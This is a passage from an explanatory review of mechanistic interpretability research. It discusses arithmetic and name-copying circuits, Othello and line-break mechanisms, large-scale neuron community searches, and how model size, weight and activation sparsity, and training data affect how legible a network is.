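Ameisen and colleagues say that the heuristics they found are much like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and they describe their rough and exact paths as essentially a version of the calculation that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. But some of the features that Ameisen and colleagues found, such as those for sums that start with a particular digit, don't fit the wave description. The numbers of neurons don't conflict, because Nikankin and colleagues counted neurons across 16 layers, while Feucht and colleagues ablated neurons in one layer and left the others intact.

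Researchers still disagree about whether to call this an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a real algorithm would generalise better than the models do. That is weak evidence, because even an exact procedure makes mistakes when it runs on noisy values, and in the example above 85 scores almost as well as 95. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has shown how the waves combine. A reader can follow the plan (place both numbers on several circles, add the angles, choose the answer that fits them all), but it leaves out this central step and some of the features. The evidence for the plan also comes from different models, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read numbers digit by digit may add differently.

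### Names, board games and line breaks

The best-known circuit in a language model completes the sentence about Ann and Tom, in which Ann's name occurs twice. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and the last group copies the other name. When the researchers fixed the model's remaining heads at their average outputs, the right name kept 87% of its lead over the repeated one.

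Later checks supported the circuit more than the algorithm it was said to implement. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tried sentences in which both names occur twice, so that "drop the repeated name" no longer gives an answer. The model still did well using the same heads, so the heads were doing something broader than the published description. The same year, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for such circuits depend heavily on how the ablation is done, so the 87% partly reflects the method.

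In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could read the contents of each square from the network's activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. In 2024, another group found neurons that apply narrow rules to particular squares, and called the network a bag of heuristics.

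Both descriptions can be right, because the network can represent the board and use many separate rules to compute it. A person applies one capture rule everywhere, whereas the network may need a separate copy for each group of squares. Nikankin and colleagues point out that such rules are enough to predict legal moves reliably. They contrast this with arithmetic, where models rely on heuristics even though no single heuristic is likely to cover every result.

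A study of line breaks found a tidier procedure. In text with a fixed line width, a model should start a new line when

(characters so far) + (length of the next word) > (line width)

To break lines at a fixed width, a language model has to count characters, because tokens vary in length. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, with many features that each cover one stretch of the curve. Attention heads rotate the curve to line it up with a similar curve for the line width, which gives the room left on the line. The model then compares this with the length of the next word. A researcher who listed the features one by one would see dozens of narrow detectors and could easily mistake them for a bag of heuristics.

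Attribution graphs have also revealed intermediate steps in ordinary text. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. In rhyming couplets, the model often chose possible rhymes before it started the second line, but the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

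### Searching without choosing the task

All of these studies began with a task that people had picked. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups of related neurons without picking a task first, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they estimated which five neurons in each layer mattered most to the prediction. They then grouped neurons that appeared together across prompts much more often than chance would predict. In a preliminary test, the same estimation method had picked out 17 of the 28 addition neurons, and larger shares of those used for hours, months and weekdays.

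They tested each group, or "community", on new prompts by measuring how far an ablation shifts the model's predictions:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the ablation. If a token's probability falls from 1 to 0.5, for example, D is about 0.7. A community counts as necessary if ablating it gives a D of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if D is at most 0.2 when the researchers ablate the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are nearly always active.

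One community consists of six neurons in six layers, and makes the model more likely to predict words that start with a vowel after "an". The intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but predicts "crucial" when the six neurons are removed. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing them changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six and four of the nearly always active ones, changed it by just 0.08.

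Ablating any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others compensated. A community that copies names from earlier in the text had no such backups, and removing a single neuron from it raised D from 0.05 to 7.37.

The search found thousands of communities, including some for closing brackets, adding and multiplying. Like Cammarata, the researchers work at Goodfire, which has a stake in the result. But the method could also have shown that the communities explain very few prompts.

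### How much the explanations reach

The available coverage figures measure different things:

| Study | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts tried for which an attribution graph gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Predictions that stay the same when transcoder features replace the MLPs of a small model | 50% |
| Shilov and colleagues | New prompts on which a community explains the contribution of at least one layer | 10.3% |
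| Shilov and colleagues | The same, for at least four layers | 8.7% |
| Shilov and colleagues | The same, for at least twelve layers | 3.3% |

None of these figures measures how much of a model people understand. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 50% covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence, and matching a prediction does not require anyone to understand the features. Chance accounts for part of the 10.3%, since communities with shuffled members explained 2.9% of prompts in a smaller run, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

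The explained prompts also tend to involve simple behaviour. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort the communities and found that common phrases accounted for 31% of the prompts covered, and retrieval and computation for 3%. Their method finds frequent behaviours more easily, and they speculate that these behaviours may also be more likely to have their own small group of neurons.

Some of the computation remains unexplained because of limits in the methods. Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to some positions more than others. The search for communities of neurons examined only the last position in each prompt, so it would miss a computation that starts at earlier words. At each setting, it also assigned every neuron to a single group, although a neuron may work in several.

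Some of the remainder may have no short description. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths to the answer on almost every prompt they studied, and they report that describing the model faithfully seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph. When they asked the model which symptom a doctor should check next, its features followed a recognisable line of reasoning from symptoms to a likely disease, then to further symptoms. In such cases, the model also seemed to use many other heuristics in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

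## What size, data and sparsity do to legibility

The clearest algorithms found so far come from models far smaller than the ones most people use, so it matters how a network's parts change as it grows. In November 2026, inneratom-ai published measurements of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token.

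### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues had found that one model's loss rose by 2.9% when it kept only its strongest activations. inneratom-ai reversed the test, fixing the rise at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose:

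0.379 × 36,900 ≈ 14,000

0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000

The other dense families showed the same pattern, with a falling share and a rising number:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
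| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both sides can cite these results, because larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction but a greater number of them. Those who expect legible algorithms can point to the falling share, which is what specialisation would produce. Sceptics can reply that a full account of one prediction now involves 20 times as many neurons.

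Neither trend shows whether larger models are harder to read, because the study did not test what any neuron means. Shone and Dunlap did test this, in one model. Neuron counts alone can mislead, since a thousand neurons that do the same job need only one description. The fixed percentage also sets a stricter standard for better models: a model with a loss of 3 is allowed to get worse by 0.087, but a model with a loss of 2 by 0.058. Larger models usually have lower losses, so this may account for some of the rise. The test also measures whether a model preserves its predictions in general, and a single behaviour can need far fewer neurons. Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, needs about 200.

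A falling share can also have causes unrelated to clarity. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found in *Neurons in large language models* that larger models had more neurons that detect particular tokens, which are easy to read, but also more "dead" neurons, which do nothing. Smaller models had neurons that marked ranges of positions in the text, while larger models tracked position less explicitly. Some functions may therefore become easier to read as models grow, while others become harder.

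### Forcing most connections to zero

Models of different sizes differ in many ways at once, so researchers can learn more about causes by deliberately changing one condition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until the sparsest models had about one in 1,000 left. Each neuron in such a model has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

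The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model held at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

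Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It does not count brackets exactly. An attention head averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far:

signal = (opening brackets) / (tokens)

A later head checks whether the signal is above a threshold, say 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives a signal of 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Few explanations of language models have passed such a direct test on new inputs.

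However, the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and could only partly explain the third. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits more legible but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult.

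The search for small circuits can also mislead. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search found a circuit even for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit needed about 30 parts for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 parts for choosing "he" or "she".

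A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The original model was right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of these sentences wrong. This failure comes from the search for circuits, so it doesn't show whether sparse training makes the models themselves more legible.

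Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by studying one weight at a time instead of extracting circuits. They removed a weight, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with rule − original loss) / (loss without weight − original loss)

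If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02, the recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if it recovered at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. On text not used to write the rules, 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% passed. Sparse training therefore helped a lot, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked.

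Researchers can also restrict how many neurons are active without restricting the connections between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Short descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% by chance. An ordinary model with the same number of neurons reached only 67%, so the extra neurons explain little of the improvement.

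This restriction cost much less than weight sparsity. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width of each MLP and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the rise. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models thousands of times larger.

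### One picture, two networks

How a network reaches a solution may also affect how legible that solution is. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the coordinates are the only inputs, the paper can also show each neuron's complete behaviour as a picture.

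The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and software made random variations of the networks behind them. The researchers trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the finished skull image.

A network can produce symmetry with one early step. If a neuron computes e^(−x²), where x is the distance to the right of the centre line, it gives 0.78 for both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Every later neuron that depends on x only through this value treats the two sides alike. The Picbreeder network was symmetric from early on, and changing one of its weights could make the mouth taller or close an eye. In the trained network, the hidden neurons had irregular, patchy patterns, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the picture.

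Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation, because separate parts of the network compute the same thing and those parts interfere with unrelated things. They suspect the order of learning is responsible. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetric before they looked like a skull, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the final picture from the start. In an earlier study, networks evolved automatically towards a fixed target picture were also more bloated than the Picbreeder originals, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

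The comparison shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal structures, but it is a poor model of language training. A network that draws one picture gains nothing from a general rule about skulls, because it never has to draw another one. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would produce a unified network. A network trained on modular addition also had a fixed target, but it found a single general method.

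Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten when the same sum was about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. They reply that a newer model could have learned separate methods that all work, as the skull network did. That is possible, but Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both reuse parts of their addition mechanisms outside arithmetic exercises. The Othello network fits the hypothesis better, because it has separate rules for different squares. Fracture seems to vary from task to task, and where it occurs, it makes a full description of the network longer, even if each piece is easy to read.

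### Why a brain cell might have one job

Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that two biological constraints push nerve cells towards roles that people can understand: firing uses energy, and a cell cannot fire at a negative rate.

Suppose two cells have to represent two independent variables, u and v, which each range evenly from −1 to 1. Each cell needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its activity from falling below zero. The cells could specialise or mix:

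Specialised: 1 + u and 1 + v

Mixed: √2 + (u + v)/√2 and √2 + (u − v)/√2

Both pairs carry the same information. Since u and v average zero, the specialised cells have a total average activity of 2, and the mixed cells have 2.83. If rates could be negative, neither pair would need a baseline, and a limit on squared activity would favour neither. Together, the ban on negative rates and the limit on activity favour the specialised code.

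The result depends on which combinations of u and v occur. If u and v are never both extreme, so that |u| + |v| is at most 1, the mixed cells need a baseline of only 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while the specialised cells still need a total of 2. The same biological constraints can therefore produce specialised cells in one setting and mixed cells in another.

Whittington and Dorrell also argue that single neurons can reveal which algorithm a network uses. In one study, small artificial networks solved exclusive-or with an extra input that encoded the answer. When this input was strong, the networks used two neurons to read it. When it was weak, they used four neurons, one for each combination of the other two inputs. The neurons' responses were enough to distinguish the two methods.

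Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", and most of their examples come from a few brain areas. The thesis also applies only loosely to recent language models, because most neurons in these models can have negative activations and weight decay usually penalises squared weights, which by itself favours no particular axes. If the thesis is right, brains may be under more pressure than language models to develop readable single units.

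### The texts that researchers test

The example of the two cells shows that training data can shape a network's parts. Test data also affect what researchers notice about those parts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters suggests trying new kinds of text before concluding that neurons are readable in general. These include random words, jailbreak prompts, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and a randomly generated environment whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

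The essay reports no experiments, so it cannot show how much the results would change. Its title also goes too far if it means that only the data matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared sparse and dense models trained on the same stories, and the readable share of nonzero weights was about six times as large in the sparse one. Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable by changing its architecture while keeping the same training images. Legibility depends on both the network and the inputs, so a claim about it should specify both.

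### From constrained networks to ordinary ones

A legible sparse network shows that a short method for the task exists and that training can find it. An ordinary network might still use a different method. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, can learn either of two algorithms, known as the Clock and the Pizza. To learn about ordinary networks from sparse ones, researchers need evidence linking the methods the two use.

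Gao and colleagues used a sparse model's bracket circuit to predict failures on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability also failed on them. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model add a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that sparse and dense models share some structure, but the evidence covers only a few simple behaviours in small models.

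Another approach is to simplify a model after training. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-7B further to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping its loss below a set limit. The resulting model used only 0.44% of the possible connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the two models they tested, circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Much of the original attention was therefore unnecessary for predicting text. But the extra training may have changed how the model does these tasks as well as removing unneeded connections, so the simplified circuits are only hypotheses about the original model.

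Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse ones. An ordinary model's computation could therefore have readable parts even when its individual neurons are hard to interpret. The result is direct evidence that compression can cause mixing, but it doesn't show how much this happens in frontier models, because the researchers forced the compression.

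Constraints that developers already use for other reasons are more relevant to those models. Many large models are mixtures of experts because activating only some of the parameters saves computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widened as each token used a smaller share of the experts. The router's sorting of tokens may account for part of the gap, but a model built this way may still be easier to read than a dense one, at no extra cost to the developer. Weight sparsity has no such commercial advantage so far, and Gao and colleagues think that models trained with it are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.
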